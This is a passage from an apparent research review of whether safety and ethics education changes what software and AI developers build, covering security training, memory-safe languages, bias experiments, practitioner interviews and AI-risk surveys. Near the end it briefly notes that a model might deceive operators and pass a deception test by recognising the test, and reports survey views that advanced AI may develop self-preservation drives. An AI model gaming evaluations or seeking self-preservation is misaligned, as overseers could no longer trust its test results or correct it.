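The best-known large-scale effort to train programmers took place at Microsoft. In early 2002, after a series of damaging attacks on its software, the company stopped normal development of Windows, and about 8,500 engineers spent roughly ten weeks on security training and on searching existing code for flaws.

Microsoft issued less than half as many serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 as for its predecessor, Windows 2000, in comparable periods after release. This comparison comes from *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2004) by Steve Lipner, who worked on security at Microsoft.

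Training was only one of several changes. Engineers analysed how attackers might target each part of the system, reviewed old code and ran automatic tools to find errors. They switched off features that most customers did not need, and used a compiler setting that makes a program shut down when it detects certain attacks on its memory. The company's leaders had told everyone that security now came before new features, and they delayed the product to show that they meant it.

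A flaw that Microsoft announced in March 2003 shows how these changes overlapped. It let attackers take over Windows 2000 machines through their built-in web server. Windows Server 2003 was safe because engineers had fixed the faulty code during the 2002 campaign. But Microsoft pointed out that the attack would probably have failed even without the fix. The new version did not run the web server unless an administrator installed it, and the vulnerable feature was off even then. The server also rejected the extremely long web addresses the attack required.

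The engineers may have found the faulty code because of their training or because they finally had time to reread it. The other protections would have worked even if nobody had found it.

The bulletins are also an imperfect measure, because they cover only flaws that somebody discovered, and one bulletin can cover many flaws. One from April 2004 dealt with 14 vulnerabilities in different versions of Windows. The comparison is still reasonable evidence that the whole campaign improved Windows, because a drop of more than half is large and the engineers made specific changes that could have caused it. But it is not a fair test of training, because Microsoft's engineers, unlike Türpe's team, were also given time to apply the lesson and the authority to delay the product.

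### Safe defaults and the Android record

Some researchers doubt that educating programmers is the best way to reduce vulnerabilities. In a 2008 paper quoted by Ryan and colleagues, Wurster and van Oorschot argued that the industry should build and enforce technical solutions instead of assuming that developers will learn to do the right thing. Ryan and colleagues agree that better tools are important but say programmers still need to understand the risks of the languages and platforms they use.

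Google uses tools to prevent programmers' mistakes. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), Google security engineer Christoph Kern argues that even careful experts will make some mistakes if their tools give them enough chances. If a program has 10,000 places where programmers could introduce a certain kind of flaw, and they get 1% of them wrong, it will have 100 flaws. A course that halved the error rate would be a great success by the standards of this field, but it would still leave 50 flaws, and an attacker may need only one. A safe default instead removes most of the 10,000 opportunities for error.

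Memory-safe languages are the clearest example. In older languages such as C and C++, programmers manage a program's memory themselves. A small mistake can let the program write past the end of the space reserved for a piece of data, or use memory it has already released. Attackers can exploit such errors to take over a device. Languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects code that might contain one unless the programmer marks that section as an exception.

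Around 2019, Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages. In 2019, memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24%, as Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*. In November 2025, Vander Stoep reported in *Rust in Android* that it had dropped below 20% for the first time.

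The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not fall only because other kinds became more common. Google brought the number down quickly by changing the language used for new code, without rewriting most of its old code. Vander Stoep and Rebert explain that memory vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code, because developers gradually find and fix the ones in older code.

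Google also improved its testing and other defences during these years, so the language may not explain all of the improvement. A comparison within Android is fairer because the company and product are the same. By late 2025, Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. The historical rate for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million lines. People have had longer to find flaws in the older code, and Google did not choose at random which parts to write in Rust. Neither is likely to explain such a large difference, especially since Rust's compiler is designed to reject this type of error.

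Android's move to Rust still required education, because Google's engineers had to learn the language, and the Android team wrote a course to teach it. A programmer who forgets part of that course will usually get a compiler error, whereas a C++ programmer who forgets a lesson about memory may release a vulnerability. The people who choose a company's programming languages also need to understand this risk, and educating those few people could affect the work of thousands of others.

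Safe defaults work best when a computer can recognise the mistake. A memory-safe language will not stop a programmer from storing passwords without protection or giving customers access to each other's files. AI developers face the same limit. A company can automatically block the release of any model that has not passed a test for biased predictions, but somebody still has to decide what the test should measure and what result counts as a pass.

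## Experiments with people who build AI systems

Researchers have tested several ways of making AI developers more aware of the harm their systems can do, but most of the tests measured only what the developers noticed or intended. A 2019 experiment also measured the programs that engineers built. A short reminder that the data might be biased made the programs more accurate, though mostly not by reducing their bias. Engineers who also received a technical guide did worse than those who received only the reminder.

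### One task and four groups of engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information they put on a job application. The engineers trained their programs on a sample of people whose scores they could see, then predicted the scores of 20,000 others. The researchers had the real scores from an international survey of adult skills, so they could check all 8.2 million predictions.

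Most of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded assignment. They had an average of 1.2 years of work experience, and 31% had worked as software engineers at a well-known company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who had almost four years of work experience on average.

Chance decided which of four packages each engineer received.

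| Group | Training data | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased | None |
| Representative data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guide | Biased | The same reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting a biased sample |

The biased sample contained too many people who fit the stereotype about who is good at mathematics. If a sample leaves out many of the women with high scores, a program trained on it will underestimate women's scores. One way to correct this is to give more weight to underrepresented people. For example, if a sample has 10 high-scoring women where a representative one would have 30, the program can count each of them three times.

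The researchers also varied the rewards within each group. According to Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) registered plan for the experiment, also called *Biased Programmers?*, students had to reach a certain accuracy to pass and could earn extra credit by exceeding it. The researchers randomly assigned each student a higher or lower threshold and a large or small amount of extra credit. Under the plan, freelancers could earn prizes and bonuses for accuracy.

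These rewards gave every engineer a reason to correct the bias. The researchers measured accuracy on a representative population, so a program that underestimated women would score lower.

The researchers audited a program to find out whether it treated men and women differently. They gave it pairs of profiles that were identical except for gender. If it predicted a score of 260 for the man and 250 for the woman, the 10-point difference was due to gender alone.

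### Better data did more than education

Most of the bias in the predictions came from the biased data. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs, and about a third of this improvement came from the engineers' own behaviour. They spent more hours on the task than engineers with biased data and responded more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that engineers are more willing to work extra hours when the data are good because each hour achieves more.

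Representative data therefore worked rather like a safe default. Someone still had to collect the data properly. As with programming languages, educating the people who decide how to collect it may help most, though the experiment did not test this.

The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by reducing the variance of their predictions. Bias, in the statistical sense, is how far the average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how widely predictions scatter around their average. In the invented example below, a woman's real score is 250 and five engineers in each group predict it.

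| Group | Five predictions | Average | Bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 210, 230, 240, 250, 270 | 240 | −10 | 400 | 500 |
| Reminder | 230, 235, 240, 245, 250 | 240 | −10 | 50 | 150 |

The average squared error, a common measure of accuracy, equals the squared bias plus the variance. In this example, the reminder cuts that error by 70%, but the programs still underestimate the woman by 10 points on average.

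Reducing variance alone can make the outcome worse for her. If an employer accepts anyone with a predicted score of at least 250, two of the five programs in the first row would accept her, but only one in the second row would. The programs have become more accurate, but more of them now reject a qualified candidate. An AI company that judged its training by overall accuracy would count this as a success.

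The four-page published summary of the experiment describes the results in words and does not give effect sizes, which are in a longer paper. It therefore shows which interventions helped but not whether the improvements were large enough to matter to an employer or an applicant.

The experiment could also have missed a modest reduction in bias. With about 100 engineers in each group, it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had planned for 464 participants, including 200 freelancers, but the final sample was smaller and contained far fewer working professionals.

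### Why the technical guide did not help more

Engineers who understood the guide reduced the bias in their programs, but most engineers did not follow its advice. As a group, those who received the guide wrote worse programs than those who received only the reminder.

The comparison between the two groups is the stronger evidence because engineers were randomly assigned to receive the guide. Those who understood the method may have been more skilled or diligent to begin with, like the San Diego employees who chose to finish an interactive lesson.

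Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had expected some of this, warning in their plan that engineers might ignore the new techniques, fail to understand them or apply them incorrectly, and that standard methods might be good enough. It is harder to explain why the guide group did worse than the reminder group, since an engineer who ignores a paper should do no worse than one who never received it. Perhaps some engineers applied the method badly, or spent time on the paper instead of checking their programs.

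The result is evidence against handing out a technical paper, but it provides little evidence about a course in which an instructor has engineers practise the correction and reviews their attempts. The experiment also predates modern coding assistants. An engineer who asks one to correct for a biased sample may now get working code in minutes, but somebody still has to ask, and programmers in later experiments sometimes rejected an assistant's good advice.

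The reminder did not reduce bias, although one sentence about secure passwords had a large effect in the Bonn experiments. But the tasks differed. A programmer can protect passwords by copying a standard solution, while an engineer correcting a biased sample has to work out who is missing from it. The Bonn instruction also specified a result, while the reminder only raised the possibility of a problem.

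Cowgill and colleagues also gave the engineers a test of implicit bias, which measures how readily people associate men with careers. Engineers with low scores did not write less biased programs, and neither did women or members of ethnic minorities. These comparisons were not randomized, but they give little support to the idea that reducing engineers' prejudice would make their software less biased when the data are the main source of the problem.

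Programs written by two men were more likely to make the same errors than programs written by a man and a woman, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's improved accuracy. A company could get this benefit without training its engineers.

### A code of ethics and a remembered scandal

Other researchers have tested how education affects steps that come before the finished product. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, studied the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Their participants were software developers in general, 63 of them students and 105 professionals with at least five years of experience.

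Participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the code of ethics and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions developers had posted online.

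The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) said they would build test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%). Among the students, the figures were 5 of 29 (17%) and 7 of 34 (21%).

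The 95% interval for the professionals runs from 13 percentage points fewer to 24 points more, so the code could have had a useful effect that the study did not detect. The comparison group also read that the company took ethics seriously, which may have had some of the same influence as the code. The study therefore tests whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal.

Choosing an answer in a questionnaire is also much easier than refusing a manager's request, and interventions usually change intentions more than behaviour. A code that leaves intentions unchanged is therefore unlikely to change what people build, unless a company enforces it.

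McNamara and colleagues found a more promising pattern by accident. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the dilemmas had been willing to build the software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it (27%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). The researchers suggest that stories of real failures might influence developers where a code of ethics does not.

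Students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway, and those who refused to build the software may have been the ones thinking about why it was wrong. Showing the story to a random half of the participants before they decided would show whether it affected their decisions.

### Showing developers what could go wrong

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that Google researchers built for people who create AI applications by writing prompts, the instructions that tell a language model what to do. The tool compares a prompt with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms. A warning symbol becomes more prominent when many of the reports resemble the prompt. Clicking on it opens a list of related incidents, along with possible uses and harms of the application, which a language model generates. The full version also lets people build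 a diagram that links each use to the people it affects and the harm it might do them.

The designers' early interviews supported putting the warning inside a program that people already use. None of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI had previously thought about harm when writing prompts, and one software engineer said they avoided compliance tools such as checklists unless forced to use them.

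The researchers then randomly assigned 42 Google employees to the full tool, a simpler version without the diagram, or a written guide that combined two existing resources on AI harms. Half were software engineers, and nine were product managers. Before using their tool or guide, participants had ten minutes to list possible harms from an email summariser. Afterwards they did the same for an article summariser, without any help.

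People who had used the full tool listed an average of 2.42 more harms the second time, and people who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more. Those who had read the guide listed 0.14 fewer. The researchers report effect sizes of 1.21 for the full tool and 1.27 for the simpler version. These measure the average change in people's own performance relative to how much those changes varied, so they are not directly comparable with effect sizes from studies of separate groups.

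Practice is unlikely to explain the gains, because the guide group practiced just as much. Three people in that group listed fewer harms after reading the guide, and the researchers suspect the guide had tired them. The simpler version did at least as well as the full one, which suggests that building a diagram was unnecessary for this purpose.

A longer list is useful only if it includes harms that matter. Seven raters, who did not know which tool each participant had used, judged how likely and how severe the harms were, and the average ratings did not change significantly. But the raters rarely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed an improvement or a decline.

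The participants' spoken comments give a better idea of what they learned. Before the exercise, most of them began with technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterward, more of them began by asking who might use the application and for what. All three groups changed in this way, including the people who had read the guide, but the full tool had the strongest effect.

The incident reports were the least popular part of the tool. Some participants found them irrelevant to their prompts, and others did not want to spend time reading news articles. Real stories may still influence developers, because a story that closely matches the product might work better than a list selected by software. But giving developers access to a database of failures will not ensure that they read it.

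Besides listing harms, several participants thought of safeguards, such as having a person review a decision before someone's post is removed, and one considered whether the application was worth developing at all. They did not have to build any of these safeguards or abandon a real project. They listed the harms within about an hour of starting, so the study cannot show how long the new habit lasts.

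### Noticing a problem without a prompt to look for one

Everyone in the Google study knew that the task was to find harms, but at work developers have to notice problems while doing something else. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) tested whether documentation helps developers notice problems in that situation.

Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a facial recognition system for a fictional chain of jewellery stores that wanted to recognise repeat thieves and predict suspicious behaviour. The engineers received a sample of the training data containing 171 photographs, about 71% of men and 89% of white people. They thought aloud for about 25 minutes while Boyd recorded their screens.

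Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, a document that explains where a dataset came from, what it contains and how people should use it. The datasheet stated that the photographs were mostly of white men and that the people in them might not have agreed to publication.

Boyd recorded when each engineer first raised an ethical issue.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
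|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before a question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to a direct question about ethical or legal issues | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The datasheet group did better by about 30 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 9 points worse to 69 points better. Boyd concludes that datasheets help engineers notice ethical issues. The sample is too small for this difference alone to establish that, but the recordings make it more plausible. Four of the seven engineers who raised an issue unprompted did so while reading the datasheet, and the one person who never raised an issue had not opened it.

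One engineer joked while reading most of the document and dismissed the sections on confidentiality as irrelevant to the task. After reading that nobody had analysed how the project might affect the people in the photographs, the engineer said, "I'm starting to think other thoughts here beyond the immediate task at hand."

Of the 23 engineers, 22 named an ethical issue by the end of the interview, including all 12 who had no datasheet. Five of those 12 did so only when Boyd asked directly. Most of the engineers therefore needed a reason to think about the ethical problems of facial recognition during the work, rather than a course telling them that those problems exist. The programmers in Bonn similarly needed someone to mention password security. The sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so engineers in both groups may have been unusually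 alert to racial bias.

Engineers who noticed the same issue did not always reach the same conclusion. One who had read the datasheet worried that a false alarm could bring the police into a store and end in violence. Another, who also had a datasheet, preferred more false alarms to missed thieves because a missed thief would cost the client more. The two would have built different systems. Boyd asked for a plan rather than a finished system, so the study cannot show whether the engineers with a datasheet would have built a fairer one.

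### When a warning leads to a worse decision

Managers often decide whether a company uses an AI system at all, and education can affect that decision in unintended ways. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, tested how managers respond to different arguments about AI bias. Arguments that bias is inescapable led managers to abandon AI in favour of human review, even when the AI would have reduced gender or racial disparities, and even when engineers could feasibly have addressed the remaining problems.

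Arguments that compared AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. A manager who learns only that an algorithm is biased may forget that human reviewers are biased too. Awareness training could therefore change a decision and still leave applicants worse off. Evaluators would need to measure what happened to applicants, because counting the managers who became more cautious would not show whether applicants were better off.

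### Why few studies measure the product

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools, including workshop guides, documentation templates and software for measuring fairness. Most of the evaluations were small, qualitative laboratory studies of whether people found a tool easy to use. Few tested whether the tool changed how people developed AI or what they produced.

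A documentation template, for example, may be meant to prevent data misuse. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to count cases of misuse among teams with and without the template.

Berman and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, have developed such tools themselves and sympathise with the difficulties. A tool that nobody can use will have no effect, so testing usability first makes sense. Researchers also have limited money and limited access to companies, and they disagree about how to measure goals such as fairness. The review covers only public documents, so it may have missed better evaluations that companies kept private, but those would not help anyone outside the companies decide which tools to adopt.

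Schools and hospitals differ as much as companies do, but researchers in education and medicine have developed standards for testing what works. Berman and colleagues recommend a framework for responsible AI tools similar to the What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education set up to judge the quality of studies of teaching methods.

Researchers could run some product tests without a new framework, for example by combining Boyd's experiment with the mathematics experiment. They could give a datasheet to a random half of a group of engineers, have every engineer build a working system, and compare the systems' error rates for different groups of people. This would be more expensive than having engineers think aloud for an hour, but it would show whether those who noticed a problem did anything about it.

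### From biased predictions to advanced AI

A program trained on an unrepresentative sample may look accurate when the developer tests it on similar people, but make biased predictions about people the sample left out. More advanced AI may also fail in situations its training did not cover.

In the mathematics experiment, however, the researchers could compare every prediction with a real score and use paired applicants to isolate the effect of gender. Researchers cannot check answers this way for a question such as whether a model would deceive its operators given the opportunity, because a model that passes a test for deception may only have recognised the test.

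The experiment also rewarded engineers for reducing bias, whereas safety work at a company often competes with features and deadlines. The reminder improved accuracy that the engineers were already being rewarded for, so its success is weak evidence that a reminder would persuade developers to give up features or time for safety.

The technical guide's failure is more likely to generalize. Most engineers did not follow the guide, even though it described established methods for a known problem. Developers facing a risk that nobody knows how to fix would have even less guidance.

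Education might work better at an AI company than in the experiment. A developer who believes that a model could cause mass casualties has a stronger motive to learn than most students have to care whether a homework program underestimates women. Developers at a large company may also have months to study a risk and specialist colleagues to help them. But many people build an advanced model, whereas each engineer in the experiment controlled the whole program.

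## What AI practitioners say happens after they learn about a risk

In interviews, people who try to make AI products safer often say that their colleagues agree with them but have a product to launch, and that managers will not delay the launch. Many also say that they or their colleagues do not know enough, which a course might fix. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and very little comes from the companies that build the most advanced models.

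### What AI researchers know about safety

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of safety research and asked them to rate how well they knew four terms. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a major machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, one in six worked in industry and about one in eleven was an AI safety researcher.

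| Term | Meaning | Know it well or a fair amount | Have never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Controlling and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to seek certain things, such as their own survival, whatever their main goal | 21% | 63% |
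| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure counts the people who knew it at least fairly well.

The ratings measure vocabulary, and people can understand an idea without knowing its name. Although few of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what the term describes. More than 40% were also unfamiliar with two technical terms that Field took from university machine learning courses. Most of the experts (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

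A larger survey also found that researchers took the risk seriously. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and an average of 16.2% for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over the future, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attended the event in the paper's title, held at Harvard, gave an average of 50.5% before it began. Their question was worded slightly differently, but the gap suggests that the results of such surveys depend heavily on who chooses to answer.

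Awareness of more ordinary harms has grown. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Companies use "responsible AI" to cover work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of these issues as relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work didn't raise them. In more recent studies, people in a wide range of roles could explain why these issues mattered.

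More than 120 of the studies found that even people responsible for this work often lacked the necessary expertise or training. More than 120 also reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development, so the counts do not show which obstacle matters more.

### Why knowledge and concern go together

In Field's survey, experts who knew more about safety research were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

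The survey cannot establish that learning about safety makes practitioners worry more about AI, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated.

The few safety researchers in the sample could account for most of that correlation. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics. If the safety researchers also rated their familiarity with the term two points higher than everyone else, that difference alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2. Knowledge and concern could then be almost unrelated among the other experts, who are the people a course would be meant to teach.

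### Changing a researcher's mind

Field also ran a small experiment that better tests whether teaching causes concern. Each expert received one of four short readings, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an essay by Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other technologies. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction.

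The experts rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people, about 22 per group, continued past the reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took less than five minutes. Still, the experiment was the only part of the survey that tested teaching, and it gives little support to Field's suggestion about unfamiliarity.

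A long conversation may have a larger effect. In early 2022 Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and asked them to respond to standard arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. The interviews in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* lasted 40 to 60 minutes. When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

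The invitation did not mention AI safety, so the people who accepted were probably not unusually interested in it. But the response rate was very low, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people. Friendly people may also be more willing to tell an interviewer that the conversation mattered. There was no control group, so we can't know how many would have changed their minds without the conversation.

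Researchers seem to prefer arguments from their own field. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, 28 machine learning researchers read several introductions to AI safety and preferred those written for people like them, which tended to be more technical and less philosophical. Field's experts likewise rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but it did not change their beliefs significantly more than the other readings did. A course built from the most popular materials might therefore change few minds.

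None of these studies looked for changes that others could see, such as new safety tests in a project's records. People can change their opinions about a risk without changing their work, and their own reports of changes are weaker evidence than observed changes.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a study of practitioners who had taken little interest in responsible AI, or "RAI". Some received "sticky stories", which were meant to be memorable, and the rest were a comparison group. In the comparison group, people whose companies already required harm reviews mostly listed obvious harms and routine fixes. One asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" Some of those who received the stories connected them to gaps in their own work and named actions they intended to take. The sample was too small for statistical claims, and people often don't do what they intend, but the result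 fits the earlier hint that students who remembered the Volkswagen scandal were less willing to repeat it.

### What happens when someone raises a concern

Many company employees already know about a risk and want to do something about it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees generally found product teams agreeable. One said colleagues were happy to help, and another said nobody was hostile. But teams under pressure to release a product would reply, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

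Advice could change a product's design if the team asked for it while the product was still an idea. But teams often asked only after they had trained the model, when any serious change would delay the launch. A course could teach engineers to ask earlier, but the interviewees mainly wanted leaders to require early reviews and give reviewers the authority to insist on changes. The software team that fixed its vulnerabilities without changing its routines also lacked this kind of requirement.

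Companies also reward results they can measure, and safety is hard to measure. Engineers given tools for measuring fairness often asked what score they had to reach, and there was usually no clear answer. One interviewee had been an intern at a company that made money by keeping users' attention. The intern's job was to find evidence that making a product more responsible would save more money than it cost, but the intern never saw evidence strong enough to persuade the company. The intern also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Reorganisations like these cut people off from the colleagues they had persuaded.

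*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports similar complaints from 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Most said that existing metrics did not capture the value of their responsible AI work, which made it hard to get credit for it. Eleven of the 26 did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity or a new law. Some employees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if investigative journalists found out about a problem. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. In those cases knowledge seems to have led to a change at work, but it took people willing to work unpaid and sometimes risk their careers.

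Whether a concern leads to a change depends heavily on what the problem threatens. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. One engineer reported a possible error in software that simulated construction cranes. Everyone wanted the simulations to be right because there had been several well-known crane accidents. The company investigated and found the mistake.

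The same engineer also objected to a feature that rounded off property locations, which could cause people to be wrongly denied flood insurance. The engineer suggested a simple fix, flagging borderline cases for another check, but the client refused. A manager threatened to fire the engineer for not doing the work, and the engineer quit. The engineer recognised both problems and could explain them, so more training would probably not have changed either outcome.

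Refusing sometimes works. Another engineer told a manager that a rushed update to hospital software could endanger patients and refused to work on it, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. But engineers said it was easier to risk objecting if they had savings and no family to support. One explained that people on US work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and do not find another quickly. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed also felt at risk, and one had left a company for fear of having to become a whistleblower without any protection.

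Widder and colleagues recruited people who had experienced an ethical concern, so their study does not show how common such concerns are. A 2024 survey suggests they may be common. Over half of the 421 software developers surveyed said they had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). These developers evidently recognised a problem at some point, though some may have done so too late to act.

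### The case for education

*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), an interview study of 40 developers, found that they had some power to intervene for ethical reasons but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they made. A course might help these developers more than it would help the engineer with the flood insurance problem, because they could act on what they learned.

Practitioners who try to address a risk can also do it badly. Deng and colleagues describe developers who tried to prevent bias by removing people's sex from the data. This often fails, because a model can infer sex from other information, such as job history. Other developers ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Good teaching could correct these mistakes, but more time or authority would not.

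The case for a shared vocabulary is more mixed. According to Deng and colleagues, engineers often struggle to explain the results of a fairness test to designers and managers, while policy staff struggle to turn principles into instructions that engineers can follow. Common terms might help both groups. But one person Ali and colleagues interviewed avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Safety staff and engineers may therefore need to learn each other's vocabulary.

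Practitioners also want to learn how to speak up. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (2024), Madaio, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at four technology companies and 24 people who had created training on responsible AI. Most of the practitioners had taught themselves, by searching for material or asking colleagues. Many did not feel ready to apply what they had learned or to raise a concern with a manager. One asked, "How do you start a conversation about responsible AI?"

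Teachers found it difficult to prepare people for these conversations, and the interviews do not show that a course gives anyone the confidence to have them. Colleagues may matter more than courses. One engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues used the company directory to find people with similar concerns, started a discussion group and felt less alone as a result. For *The Conduit by which Change Happens* (2025), Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio ran workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry and found that much of the learning happens between colleagues as they work.

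The pressures that keep developers from acting on safety training can also make the training worse. Many of the teachers interviewed by Madaio and colleagues preferred live classes in small groups, where people can discuss difficult cases, but their employers wanted training that many staff could finish quickly, such as an exercise of 45 minutes to an hour or a five-minute video. One teacher said that employees knew their company had principles for AI but could not name any. A few of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees were enthusiastic about their companies' new internal courses, but they were describing an investment in the future, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the courses changed any products.

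### Whose accounts are missing

Like the field studies of software teams, these interviews are better evidence of how an obstacle works than of how common it is or whether removing it would make products safer. Someone whose advice a team rejected may blame the deadline rather than their own weak argument, and the team might remember the conversation differently.

Managers' accounts are no more reliable. One director told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. But the director had never consulted the company's fairness team, and academics had publicly criticised the director's part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

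Researchers seldom check these accounts by watching people work or running experiments. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, three used a method that involves watching people work, and two were controlled experiments.

The people who agree to an interview are also unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The 16 practitioners in the study by Madaio and colleagues all had some experience of responsible AI. Studies like these mostly leave out developers who have never thought about a risk, the people an introductory course is meant to reach. These studies may therefore understate how big a problem ignorance is.

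The most important group missing from this research is the staff of the leading AI companies. Deng and colleagues say researchers should study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and note that most existing studies are about older kinds of machine learning rather than systems that generate text or images. Only one of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed was working for a large technology company at the time, and fewer than 20 of Field's respondents worked in industry.

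Employees of the leading companies may know more about catastrophic risk than the average conference author, in which case a basic course would teach them little. They may also be under more pressure to release products quickly, or have more influence over their managers because they are hard to replace. The companies could learn which of these matters most by checking their records for how many safety concerns employees raised before each release and what happened to each one.

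## Training rules, safety courses and case reports from AI companies

European law requires companies to help their staff understand AI, but it doesn't require them to show that anyone learned anything or now works differently. Safety courses publish how many of their graduates work in AI safety, but that number is weak evidence of whether any product changed. Reports from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 give more direct evidence about products, because they describe two mistakes and a cancelled release. In all three cases the company already knew about the general danger, and the outcome depended mostly on whether somebody had built a check and whether a bad result could stop the work.

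### The duty to train staff in the EU

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act places a duty of "AI literacy" on companies that provide or use AI systems. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of the harm it can cause. The duty took effect in February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with encouragement, to reduce paperwork, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament and the member states kept a weaker duty instead, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 27 July 2026.

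| Version | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff have enough AI literacy |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | No duty on companies, only encouragement |
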